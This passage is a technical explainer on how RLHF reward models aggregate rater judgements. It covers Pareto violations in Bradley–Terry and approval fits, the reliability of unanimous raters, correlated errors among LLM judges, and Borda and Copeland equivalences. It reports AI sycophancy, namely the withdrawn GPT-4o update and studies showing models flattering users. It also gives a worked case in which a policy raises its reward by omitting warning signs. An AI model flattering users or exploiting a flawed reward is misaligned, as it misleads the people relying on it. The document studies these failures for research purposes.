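Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the fitted reward can violate the Pareto condition for any loss function ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. This covers the Bradley–Terry loss and most common alternatives.

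The proof starts with three outputs that have two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Suppose that 60% of the raters rank them a, b, c and the other 40% rank them c, b, a. With the Bradley–Terry loss, we can find the best rewards by hand. Let u be the gap between a and b, and v the gap between b and c. At the minimum,

σ(u) + σ(u + v) = 1.2 and σ(v) + σ(u + v) = 1.2.

So u and v are equal, and solving σ(u) + σ(2u) = 1.2 gives u ≈ 0.27. In terms of the weights, the gap between a and b is θ₁, and the gap between b and c is θ₁ + θ₂. These are equal only if θ₂ = 0, so the best weights are about (0.27, 0).

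The second feature has no effect on this reward, although the larger group may care about it. Ge and colleagues exploit this by adding a slightly moved copy of each output. For example, suppose the majority's weights are (1, 1), the minority's are (−1, 0), and c′, the copy of c, is at (−0.01, 0.02). The majority values c′ at −0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01, and the minority also values it at 0.01. Both groups value c at 0, so every rater prefers c′.

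The original weights give c′ a reward of −0.0027, below c's reward of 0. Including the copies in the data changes the weights only slightly, to about (0.26, 0.02), and c′ still scores about −0.002. The fitted reward therefore ranks c above c′, even though all the raters prefer c′.

The published proof contains a small error. It keeps the majority's weights at (1, 1) but moves c′ farther left than up, so the majority would prefer c. Giving the majority a larger weight on the second feature corrects this, and the theorem still holds.

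#### Why the fit ignores the preference

The fitted reward has to balance large disagreements about a, b and c against a tiny agreement about c and c′. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the weights can't grow without limit, because when raters disagree, a large reward gap in either direction raises the loss. Within that limit, comparisons between outputs that are far apart have the most influence on the weights. Misordering c and c′ raises that pair's loss by only about 0.001 per rater, compared with giving them equal rewards.

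The same thing can happen with a single rater if the developer limits the size of the weights directly. Following Hollender and Kraiczy, suppose the rater's weights are (0.5, 1) and the outputs are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rater values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the third output should rank above the second. But if the weights must have a length of 1, the best fit is close to (1, 0.06), which ranks the third output below the second, at about −0.09 to 0.

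The reversal between c and c′ is small because the two rated outputs are almost the same, but the reward model uses the same weights for unrated outputs that are much further apart, and it can reverse those too. An unrated output at (−1, 2) is worth 1 to both groups in the first example, compared with 0 for c, yet the fitted reward gives it about −0.21.

### The same failure with approvals

The theorem is about comparisons, and its example depends on raters who disagree about most of the outputs. With approvals, a reversal can happen even when all the raters have the same ranking.

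Suppose the first feature measures how sound an answer's advice is, and the second how fully it covers the warning signs. Every rater values an answer at the first feature plus 0.01 times the second. The raters differ only in their approval bars: 10% have a bar at −0.5, 40% at 0.5, 10% at 1.5 and 40% at 2.5. They all judge three answers, with features (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) and therefore values of 0, 1.01 and 2.04. The approval shares are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Every ballot is sincere, and ranking the answers by approval share gives the order that every rater prefers.

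The developer fits a logistic model, which predicts approval as

σ(b + w₁ × first feature + w₂ × second feature).

With three outputs and three adjustable numbers, the model can match the shares exactly. Taking the log-odds of each share gives

b = log(0.1/0.9) = −2.197
b + w₁ + w₂ = log(0.5/0.5) = 0
b + 2w₁ + 4w₂ = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The second equation gives w₁ + w₂ = 2.197, and the third gives w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.301. Subtracting the second from the third gives w₂ = −0.896, so w₁ = 3.093. No other weights fit as well, because only these predict all three shares correctly.

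The weight on warning signs is negative, although every rater likes them. The table shows how this affects two unrated answers.

| Answer | Value to every rater | True approval share | Fitted score | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 10% | −2.20 | 10% |
| (1, 1) | 1.01 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| (2, 4) | 2.04 | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |
| (1, 1.1), unrated | 1.011 | 50% | −0.09 | 48% |
| (1, 0), unrated | 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 71% |

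Everyone prefers (1, 1.1) to (1, 1), but the reward model scores it lower. The two answers would have tied at 50% if the raters had judged both, so the reversal comes from the fitted model.

The reversal involving (1, 0) is more serious. This answer has no warning signs, and every rater values it less than half as much as (2, 4), yet it gets the higher score. If the developer uses the score as the reward, training with β = 2 multiplies the odds of (1, 0) against (2, 4) by about 2.7, according to the formula in the section on ties. More generally, the policy can always raise its reward by leaving out warning signs.

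The spread of the approval bars causes this. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the log-odds of approval rise by about 2.2. If warning signs had no effect, another rise of the same size would bring (2, 4) to 90% approval. It gets only 60%, because few raters have bars between 1.01 and 2.04. The logistic model has one intercept for all raters, so it can fit the shortfall only by putting a negative weight on warning signs, the feature that rose fastest. With the first two approval shares fixed, the weight is negative whenever the share for (2, 4) is below 90%.

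Fitting a separate bar for each rater, as in the previous section, removes this cause but doesn't guarantee the right order. The ballots show only that scores should rise from (0, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 4). Many sets of weights produce that order, some with a positive weight on warning signs and some with a negative one, and each can reproduce every ballot if the bars are in the right places.

Comparisons would have worked better here. All the raters would prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0), (2, 4) to (1, 1) and (2, 4) to (0, 0). The differences in features are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4). If the developer fits a Bradley–Terry model with the usual penalty on the squares of the weights, the best weights are a sum of positive multiples of these three differences. Both weights are therefore positive, so (1, 1.1) scores above (1, 1). Approvals lead to the wrong order because they depend on the raters' bars as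 well as their preferences.

### How much this applies to large reward models

A language model's reward model is usually more complex than a weighted sum of two features. Halpern and colleagues describe a design that closely matches the theory. The developer removes the final layer of a trained language model, keeps the rest fixed, and fits a linear function of the many numbers the remaining network produces for each response. In many systems, the developer also trains the rest of the network, so the features can change to fit the ratings.

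More features make it easier to respect the preferences in the data. If everyone likes medium-length answers best, a linear reward based only on length can't rank them first, but it can if the square of the length is added. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) show in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that d features are enough for a linear reward to produce any ranking of up to d + 1 outputs, as long as the outputs' features have no special alignment. With 768 features, this allows 769 outputs. But a reward that respects every preference among the rated outputs can still reverse preferences involving other outputs. The approval example has two features and three outputs, exactly at this limit, and it still fails on new answers.

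Hollender and Kraiczy examined whether more flexible reward functions avoid the problem on the rated outputs too. They proved that it can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, even though the raters' own preferences are linear. It can also occur with neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

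Flexibility still helps, because a more flexible model needs a larger set of outputs to produce the failure. The construction for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 outputs, which is four for a linear function, eight for degree two and 112 for degree ten. The construction for a network of width ten uses 1,683 outputs, and for width 100 about 1.5 million. The outputs must also be in carefully chosen positions, which may never occur in real data. For any fixed set of outputs, a sufficiently large network could give each one its own score, which would restore the guarantee for rated outputs but not for new ones.

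*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves that adding detail to the features never increases the average error in predicting comparisons from them. However, a lower average error doesn't ensure that every unanimous pair is ranked correctly. The paper also shows that some error remains when preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because no single set of scores can match all three. Approval shares can't form cycles, so this error arises only with comparisons.

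None of these theorems covers how often reversals happen. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 groups at a time, represented each of the 2,000 statements by 768 numbers, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. The fitted reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences in the data it was fitted to, and the rate could be higher for new statements. They didn't test a fully trained neural reward model, which might do better.

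How much the theorem should worry developers is partly a matter of judgement. Micha, who co-wrote the original paper, suggests in a short summary with the same title, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2025), that it may be time to reconsider which algorithms developers use when people have diverse preferences. The original paper is more cautious. It calls its results theoretical and presents its aim as a framework for comparing methods. A reversal rate of about 2% supports the cautious reading for preferences among rated outputs. The approval example gives more reason for concern, because it requires only a feature that increases while approval levels off, without any disagreement about the ranking or unusual arrangement of outputs.

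### Building the preference into the fit

One remedy is to require the fitted reward to respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues do this with a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An output's Copeland score is the number of other outputs that a majority of raters rank below it. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining outputs that some linear reward can place there without changing earlier positions or violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score.

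The last requirement is essential. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule restricted to linear rewards can guarantee the Pareto condition if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair. Reducing every comparison to its majority winner doesn't solve the problem, because it loses the information about which preferences are unanimous.

The leximax rule always has an answer if each rater's ranking comes from some linear reward. Otherwise, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, and the rule then can't fill even the first position. Their own method allows for this by adding a separate correction to each rated output's reward:

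reward = ⟨θ, c⟩ + correction for c.

The method minimises the total size of the corrections while requiring every unanimous preference, and as many majority preferences as possible, to hold by at least a small margin. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The corrections don't help with new outputs, so a second version also penalises θ for each required preference it fails to satisfy without them.

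On the ranked statements, θ alone reversed 0.65% of unanimous preferences with the first version and 0.44% with the second, compared with 2.24% for the Bradley–Terry fit. The second version also ran about four times as fast as the Bradley–Terry fit. Again, the test used the same preferences that were used for fitting, so it doesn't show whether the improvement holds for new outputs.

Constraints of this kind can also fail when the ratings are approvals. The reward model in the approval example already ranks all three rated answers correctly, so requiring it to respect every unanimous preference among them would change nothing, and the leximax rule would accept the same faulty weights. The developer has to learn from some other source that raters like warning signs. Approvals alone may not reveal this, because every rater who approves (1, 1) would also approve (1, 1.1), and vice versa.

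If the developer asks the raters to compare those two answers and everyone prefers the second, the fit must give warning signs a positive weight. If the required margin is tiny, the best fit has a weight just above zero and predicts approval shares of about 16%, 38% and 66% for the three rated answers, whose true shares are 10%, 50% and 60%. This model predicts approvals less accurately than the original fit but no longer rewards the policy for omitting warnings. A developer who judged reward models only by how well they predict approvals would wrongly choose the original fit.

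### Choosing which outputs to rate

Better data can also prevent the reversal. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a linear reward fitted to comparisons respects every unanimous preference, including those about unseen outputs, if the differences between the compared outputs cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. Even coverage alone isn't enough, because longer differences have more influence on the fit. The result also assumes that at least two raters have different weights.

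Real comparisons won't meet these conditions exactly, but developers can move closer to them. They can rescale every difference to the same length before fitting, then give extra weight to directions that few comparisons cover. If some directions are missing, developers need to collect more comparisons. This is harder with the hundreds of features in a real reward model than with two, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons it would take.

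Approvals don't involve differences between pairs, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but varying the features separately helps for a similar reason. In the approval example, the answers with better advice also cover more warning signs, so the two effects are hard to separate. Suppose the same raters also judge an answer at (1, 4), which has the advice of (1, 1) and the warning signs of (2, 4). They value it at 1.04, so 50% approve it.

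The logistic model can no longer match every share exactly. With equal numbers of ratings for the four answers, the best fit has weights of about 0.98 on sound advice and 0.075 on warning signs. Both are positive, so (1, 1.1) now scores above (1, 1), and (2, 4) scores well above (1, 0). The approvals for (1, 1) and (1, 4) are identical, so they don't show that anyone prefers the second. They correct the order because they show that adding warning signs didn't reduce approvals.

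## Whether unanimous raters should be followed

The remedies in the previous section assume that a reward should respect raters' unanimous preferences. This is easy to defend in an election, because voters have to live with the result. If they all prefer x to y, choosing y leaves everyone with something they like less. But most raters don't have to live with the outputs they judge. For example, the three people who judged the burn answers probably had no burns themselves.

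The weight of a unanimous preference depends on the role the raters play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider, supply evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether a phrase is offensive.

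### Raters as people with a stake in the result

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from the "stakeholder population", the people whom an AI system will affect and whose preferences developers would ideally consider. They expect that consulting a broad group of these people will make the system fairer and more widely accepted. If everyone affected prefers answer A to answer B, a developer who rewards both equally withholds something they all want without benefiting anyone. On this view, the tie between the burn answers is a real failure, and a reward signal should at least be Pareto efficient.

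Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority over how a model behaves, but that a group can acquire some if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Few panels of raters have this authority. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have mostly recruited raters through online labour platforms. A developer that removes raters for disagreeing with company policy can't claim to be following the public.

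Users who rate answers to their own questions have a stronger claim to be followed, but they aren't the only people affected. Someone who asks how to handle a quarrel with a friend may like an answer that the friend would have good reason to dislike. Even if every user preferred that answer, the preference wouldn't be unanimous among all the people affected.

### Raters as a sample of users

A developer may instead treat the ratings as a poll, using the approval share to estimate how many users would find an answer acceptable. This is a good use of approvals. Coyne recommends reporting a percentage rather than a single majority label when the aim is to learn a community's opinion. The raters need no expertise, but they must resemble the users. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing raters with methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or predicting how people with different characteristics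 would rate each output and averaging the predictions over a representative mix of people.

Unanimity in a small sample is weak evidence about the population. If 80% of users prefer x to y, three randomly chosen raters will all prefer x about half the time. When n random raters all prefer x, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of users who prefer x is 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 95% for 59 raters and 74% for ten, but only 37% for three, so three unanimous raters could share a minority preference.

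These figures require random sampling, and users who choose to press a thumbs button are not a random sample. With a proper sample, a unanimous preference among ten raters is good evidence that most users share it. The developer should follow it for that reason, but no individual rater has grounds for complaint if larger samples later show the opposite preference.

### Raters as measuring instruments

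Developers can also use raters to measure quality, in the simplest case against a standard the developer sets. Coyne cites the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, who wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about difficult cases and screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under this arrangement, the company remains responsible for the standard, and if all the raters prefer x but the developer, on reflection, prefers y, the raters have misread it.

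In other cases the standard is independent of both, as with the correct treatment for a burn. The best argument for trusting a group in these cases comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose each rater has the same probability p of identifying the better of two answers, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. If p is below one half, it falls toward zero.

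A unanimous verdict is stronger evidence than a majority. The probability that it is right is

pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ).

| Raters | Majority right, p = 70% | Unanimous verdict right, p = 70% | Majority right, p = 40% | Unanimous verdict right, p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 93% | 35% | 23% |
| 9 | 90% | 99.95% | 27% | 2.5% |

Following a unanimous preference will very likely give the right answer if the raters are competent and independent, but if they are worse than chance, a developer would do better to reverse their preference.

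The theorem also bears on whether raters should count equally. Elections normally give every voter the same weight, but Conitzer and colleagues question whether AI development should do the same, since some raters have more experience and some influence others. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove that a simple majority is the most accurate rule when judges are independent and equally accurate. When accuracy varies, the best weight for a judge choosing between two options is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second. If every judge is better than chance, these weights can overturn a majority but never a unanimous verdict.

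### When counting approvals gives the best estimate

Those results concern direct choices between answers. Procaccia and Shah, in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, ask whether counting approvals is also the best way to find the truth. They assume that the options have a true ranking and that each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of it. In the main version of the model, each pair of options that a voter's ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely by a constant factor. Each voter approves the top k options in their ranking.

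Procaccia and Shah prove that in this version the options with the most approvals are exactly those most likely to be the true best. Their proof takes each possible true ranking that puts a first and pairs it with the ranking in which a and b have swapped places. A ballot contradicts a ranking whenever it approves one option and rejects another that the ranking puts higher. Compared with the original ranking, the swapped one adds

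(number of options between a and b + 1) × (approvals of a − approvals of b)

contradictions. If a has more approvals, every ranking with a first fits the ballots better than its partner with b first, so a is more likely to be the best. The same calculation works when voters approve different numbers of options, provided that the length of a ballot has nothing to do with how the voter ranks the options.

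By this result, counting makes the best use of the approvals, and the burn answers tie because three identical approvals give no reason to think either answer better. But the raters also share a preference for A, which their ballots don't show. If each rater independently orders such pairs correctly 70% of the time, that shared preference makes it 93% likely that A is better. The developer lost this evidence by asking only for approvals.

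Counting approvals can also discard useful information in the ballots. Procaccia and Shah give an example with five voters, who approve {b, c}, {b, c}, {a, d}, {a, b} and {a, c}. Options a, b and c tie with three approvals each. Under three other ways of measuring how far a voter's ranking is from the truth, b and c are more likely than a to be the best, because the result also depends on which options voters approve together.

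The practical loss was small in Procaccia and Shah's experiments. Online workers had ranked four images by the number of dots in them, or four states of a sliding puzzle by their distance from the solution. They converted each ranking into approvals of the top two images or states. A rule that had learned the pattern of errors from 90% of the data found the true best option more often than approval counting did, but by at most 4.5%.

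A reward has to rank all the options, which is harder than finding the best one. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2017) shows that when every voter approves the same number of options, the number of votes needed to recover the full ranking from approval counts grows exponentially with the number of options. In the paper's model, a voter rarely moves an option far from its true position. Nearly every voter therefore approves any two options well above the approval cut-off, and separating them takes a very large number of votes.

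### Nine judges worth about two votes

All these results assume that raters make independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

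Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors coincided. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. More judges of the same kind would add little, because the result cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and with independent errors the expected number is less than one. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, since the three most closely correlated pairs each came from two different companies. Asking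 the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli also tested the models on choosing the better of two responses, which is closer to what raters do in training. The nine judges were again worth about two independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and a predicted 99.5% for nine independent judges. Human raters seem to be less alike, since Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

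Some of the apparent errors may reflect ambiguous items. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 online workers classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students, and clearer instructions increased agreement among both the models and the students. They conclude that some texts have no single correct label. Similarly, raters can't measure quality accurately when "better" has no settled meaning. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of Kohli's result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

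When raters share errors, adding more raters can make their unanimous verdicts less reliable. Suppose that on 10% of pairs some feature misleads every rater, and that on the rest each rater is right 80% of the time, independently. Each rater is then right 72% of the time overall. With three raters, 19% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. With nine, 45% are wrong, because the raters always agree on the misleading pairs but seldom all agree on the others. If nine raters with the same overall accuracy made all their errors independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

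Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding judges may never eliminate the errors of a method that treats them as independent. In their construction, each judge is better than chance, but the judges' votes stay divided when the correct label is "bad" and cluster strongly when it is "good", sometimes on the wrong label. With enough judges, a near-unanimous "bad" is therefore a sign that the output is good. The most accurate method uses the strength of agreement to label such an output "good", while a method that assumes independence labels it "bad" however many judges the developer adds. A developer could use the most accurate method only after learning how the judges' errors depend on one another.

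### How shared approval misled OpenAI

People can share an error too, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 suggests how such an error can reach a trained model. OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down data useful in general, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but it acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its main reward signal had previously limited that tendency. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

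The results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to trial users' favourable response. It has since said it will block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

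The OpenAI case wasn't strictly a unanimous vote. Different users rated different answers, the testers had doubts, and OpenAI published no approval shares. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. But the case shows that many people's approvals can be biased in the same direction for a reason unrelated to quality, and collecting more of them wouldn't have corrected that bias.

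Later experiments measured this bias directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 11 models with human advice. On posts where an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

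Participants nevertheless rated its responses more highly. In the preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the difference at about 9%. Each participant talked to only one of the models, so they judged it on its own, as with a thumbs up, rather than comparing models. These are averages, and some participants may well have valued criticism. But participants' personality, background and attitudes to AI made little difference to the main effects, so a developer couldn't remove the bias just by recruiting a different mix of users.

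### When to follow a unanimous preference

A rule can therefore respect every unanimous preference and still reward the wrong output. Suppose a user admits to keeping a friend waiting out of spite. One reply says the friend deserved it, and another suggests an apology. If all three raters prefer the first, any Pareto-efficient rule must give it the higher reward. If they also approve both replies, approval voting violates Pareto efficiency by tying them, but this does less damage because it leaves the ratio of their probabilities as it was in the reference model.

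That is only luck, because approvals can carry the same bias. Suppose one of the three raters disapproves of the reply that suggests an apology, so its approval share is 2/3 and the flattering reply's is 3/3. If the reference model flatters the user 5% of the time and suggests an apology otherwise, training with β = 10 raises flattery to about 60% of replies. Approval voting protects against a shared mistake only if the mistake lies entirely above or below every rater's bar.

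Unanimity is still useful evidence when raters share mistakes. In Kohli's main test, the nine correlated judges were right on 90.9% of the items where they all agreed, and on only 63.1% of the rest. If a developer can expect unanimous raters to be right about 91% of the time, following them is better than ignoring them unless a wrong choice does about ten times as much harm as a right one does good. Most choices between answers aren't that lopsided. Ignoring unanimous preferences would also discard those on questions raters can judge well, such as which of two answers is correct.

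Training can make the 91% figure too optimistic, though, because the figure describes a fixed set of items and a policy learns to produce more of whatever earns a high reward. If raters consistently overrate one kind of answer, that kind becomes more common, and so do the cases in which unanimous raters are wrong. A developer therefore needs to keep checking raters' accuracy on the policy's new outputs.

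The checks have to come from people or tests that don't share the raters' weaknesses. A sixth model judge with the same doubt would not have corrected the five that doubted the capitals of former states, but checking an atlas would have. For personal advice, a developer could ask users weeks later whether they still think the advice was good, or consult people on the other side of the conflict. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities, so a developer can rely on experts for medical accuracy and on a representative sample for offensiveness.

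In the burn case, a doctor could confirm that the warning signs are accurate and worth including. Unless the doctor disagreed, the developer would have good reason to give answer A the higher reward. The raters' preference would then be unanimous and well founded, and giving both answers the same reward would ignore it.

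## How other rules treat the same judgements

If a developer decides to follow the raters' preference for the burn answer with the warning signs, the reward has to record that preference. Other ways of asking raters and counting their answers can do this, but each has drawbacks.

Suppose five raters judge four answers to the burn question. As before, x recommends cool water and lists the warning signs, y recommends only the water, and z recommends butter. A new answer, w, recommends water and a hospital visit for every burn, however small. Three raters like this caution and rank the answers w, x, y, z. The other two think it wastes people's time and rank them x, y, w, z. On a scale from 0 to 10, all five give x a 9, y a 7 and z a 2, while w gets a 10 from the first three and a 4 from the other two. Each rater approves the answers they score at least 5.

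| Answer | Approvals | Times named favourite | Comparisons won, out of 15 | Majority contests won | Average grade | Approvals, ties broken by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 9.0 | 1st |
| y | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7.0 | 2nd |
| w | 3 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 7.6 | 3rd |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4th |

All five raters prefer x to y, and all five rank z last. Approval ties x with y, and counting favourites ties y with z. The other four methods respect every unanimous preference here but rank w differently. w comes first when majorities decide each contest, second when options are ranked by comparisons won or by average grade, and third when approvals take priority.

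### Why training on comparisons gives a Borda count

Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Answer x gets two points from each of the first three raters and three from each of the others, or 12 in total, which is also the number of comparisons it wins.

Bradley–Terry training produces the same order if the reward model can give every output any score and raters compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Let P(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b. Training minimises

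−Σ P(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

summed over all ordered pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a, b).

The right side is a's Borda count divided by the number of raters. Adding one half to each side, as if a had also tied with itself, turns the left side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all outputs b, including a. This function is the same for every output and always increases with t, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

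The proof assumes that the best rewards are finite, but answer z never wins, so its reward would fall without limit. A small penalty of (λ/2)r² on each reward prevents this, and it adds only λr(a) to the left side, which still increases with r(a). Without the penalty, the other three rewards settle at about 0.31 for x, 0 for w and −1.24 for y as z's reward falls. Because x did much better against y than w did, the model predicts that x beats w 58% of the time, even though w won 60% of their comparisons.

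Those rewards would reverse the reference model's preference for y. With β = 2, the gap of 1.55 multiplies the odds of x over y by about 22. If x starts a third as likely as y, it ends up about seven times as likely.

If every rater prefers answer x to answer y, and their preferences are consistent, the Borda count ranks x above y. Any rater who prefers y to a third answer must also prefer x to it, so x does at least as well as y against every other answer, and x wins every direct comparison with y. As with approvals, a restricted reward model can still break this guarantee.

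Incomplete comparisons can also lead to violations of Pareto efficiency. Suppose one rater ranks four answers c, d, x, y and another ranks them x, y, c, d. The developer asks for one comparison per pair. The first rater compares x with c and d, and the second handles every other pair. Answer x loses to c and d because the first rater ranks both above it, while y beats them because the second rater ranks both below it. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives y a reward 1.1 higher than x's, even though both raters prefer x to y and x beat y in the only direct comparison.

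Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) give a smaller example in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, with one label for each of three pairs. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all three rewards are equal, although the only label comparing a and b favours a. Having one rater rank the whole set avoids this, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking produced six to 36 comparisons.

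### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

When several raters compare the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on these labels ranks outputs by the number of others they beat by majority, which is Copeland's rule. This follows from the proof above, because majority labels replace each P(a, b) with 1 or 0, so the right side of the equation becomes a count of majority wins.

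Xiao and colleagues also prove that this method keeps unanimous preferences when every rater ranks every output. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and every output that y beats.

In the burn example, majority labels put w first, since three of the five raters prefer it to every other answer. Xiao and colleagues count it as an advantage of Copeland's rule that it always puts such an answer first. The Borda count may choose a compromise instead, and Halpern and colleagues note the classic objection that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. But two of the five raters find w unacceptable, while nobody objects to x, and x would take first place if just one of w's supporters changed sides.

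### Asking only for a favourite

Counting favourites leaves y tied with z because x and w are always available. If raters instead see random sets of answers, y will sometimes be the best in the set.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study training data of this kind. The developer samples N outputs, someone picks the best, and training treats it as preferred to a rejected output. If the developer samples the rejected output independently, the best Bradley–Terry reward is

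r(y) = log(probability that y is the pick / probability of sampling y) + a constant.

They prove that this reward preserves the order when all the picks follow a single underlying measure of quality. The result also holds when raters unanimously prefer x to y but disagree about other outputs. For each rater, the ratio inside the logarithm is higher for x than for y, so the average over raters is higher too.

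How often an answer is the best in its set depends on the size of the set. Suppose the four answers are equally likely and a rater ranks them x, w, y, z, from best to worst. Answer y is the best in 19% of random sets of two, but in only 0.4% of sets of eight. Large sets widen the reward gaps between outputs but leave few comparisons among middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend large sets when labels are scarce, and smaller ones when labels are cheap or outputs are expensive to generate.

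A developer could also set the policy's probability of giving each answer to the share of raters whose favourite it is, so that it gives w 60% of the time and x 40%. This method is known as random dictatorship. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that it is Pareto efficient, meaning it never produces an answer that everyone ranks below another, and that it represents each group of raters in proportion to its size. However, the developer has to ask raters for their favourites, because different sets of rankings can give the same result in every pairwise comparison but have different favourites.

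### What the other rules cost

| Method | Unanimous preference | Judgements per rater for eight outputs | Do near-copies affect other outputs? | Separates acceptable from unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Can tie | 8 | No | Yes |
| Favourite of a fixed set | Can tie below first place | 1, after reading all eight | Yes | No |
| All comparisons | Kept | 28 | Yes | No |
| Majority-labelled comparisons | Kept | 28 | Yes | No |
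| Grades | Can tie if the scale is coarse | 8 | No | If the scale has a pass mark |
| Approval, then comparison | Kept | 8 to 36 | Only within ties | Yes |

The entries for unanimous preferences assume that every rater judges every output consistently. The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs, as *IRPM* (2026) notes for model judges that compare responses during training. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, and 64 make 2,016. Comparing each output with only a few others requires fewer judgements, but *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that an output's reward then depends on which others it is compared with. Its method for image generation trains the reward model with comparisons but uses it to score each image separately, so that the policy can learn from larger groups.

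One advantage of comparisons over separate approvals is that the same person always sees both answers, so a strict rater can't lower x's score by judging x alone.

#### Near-copies

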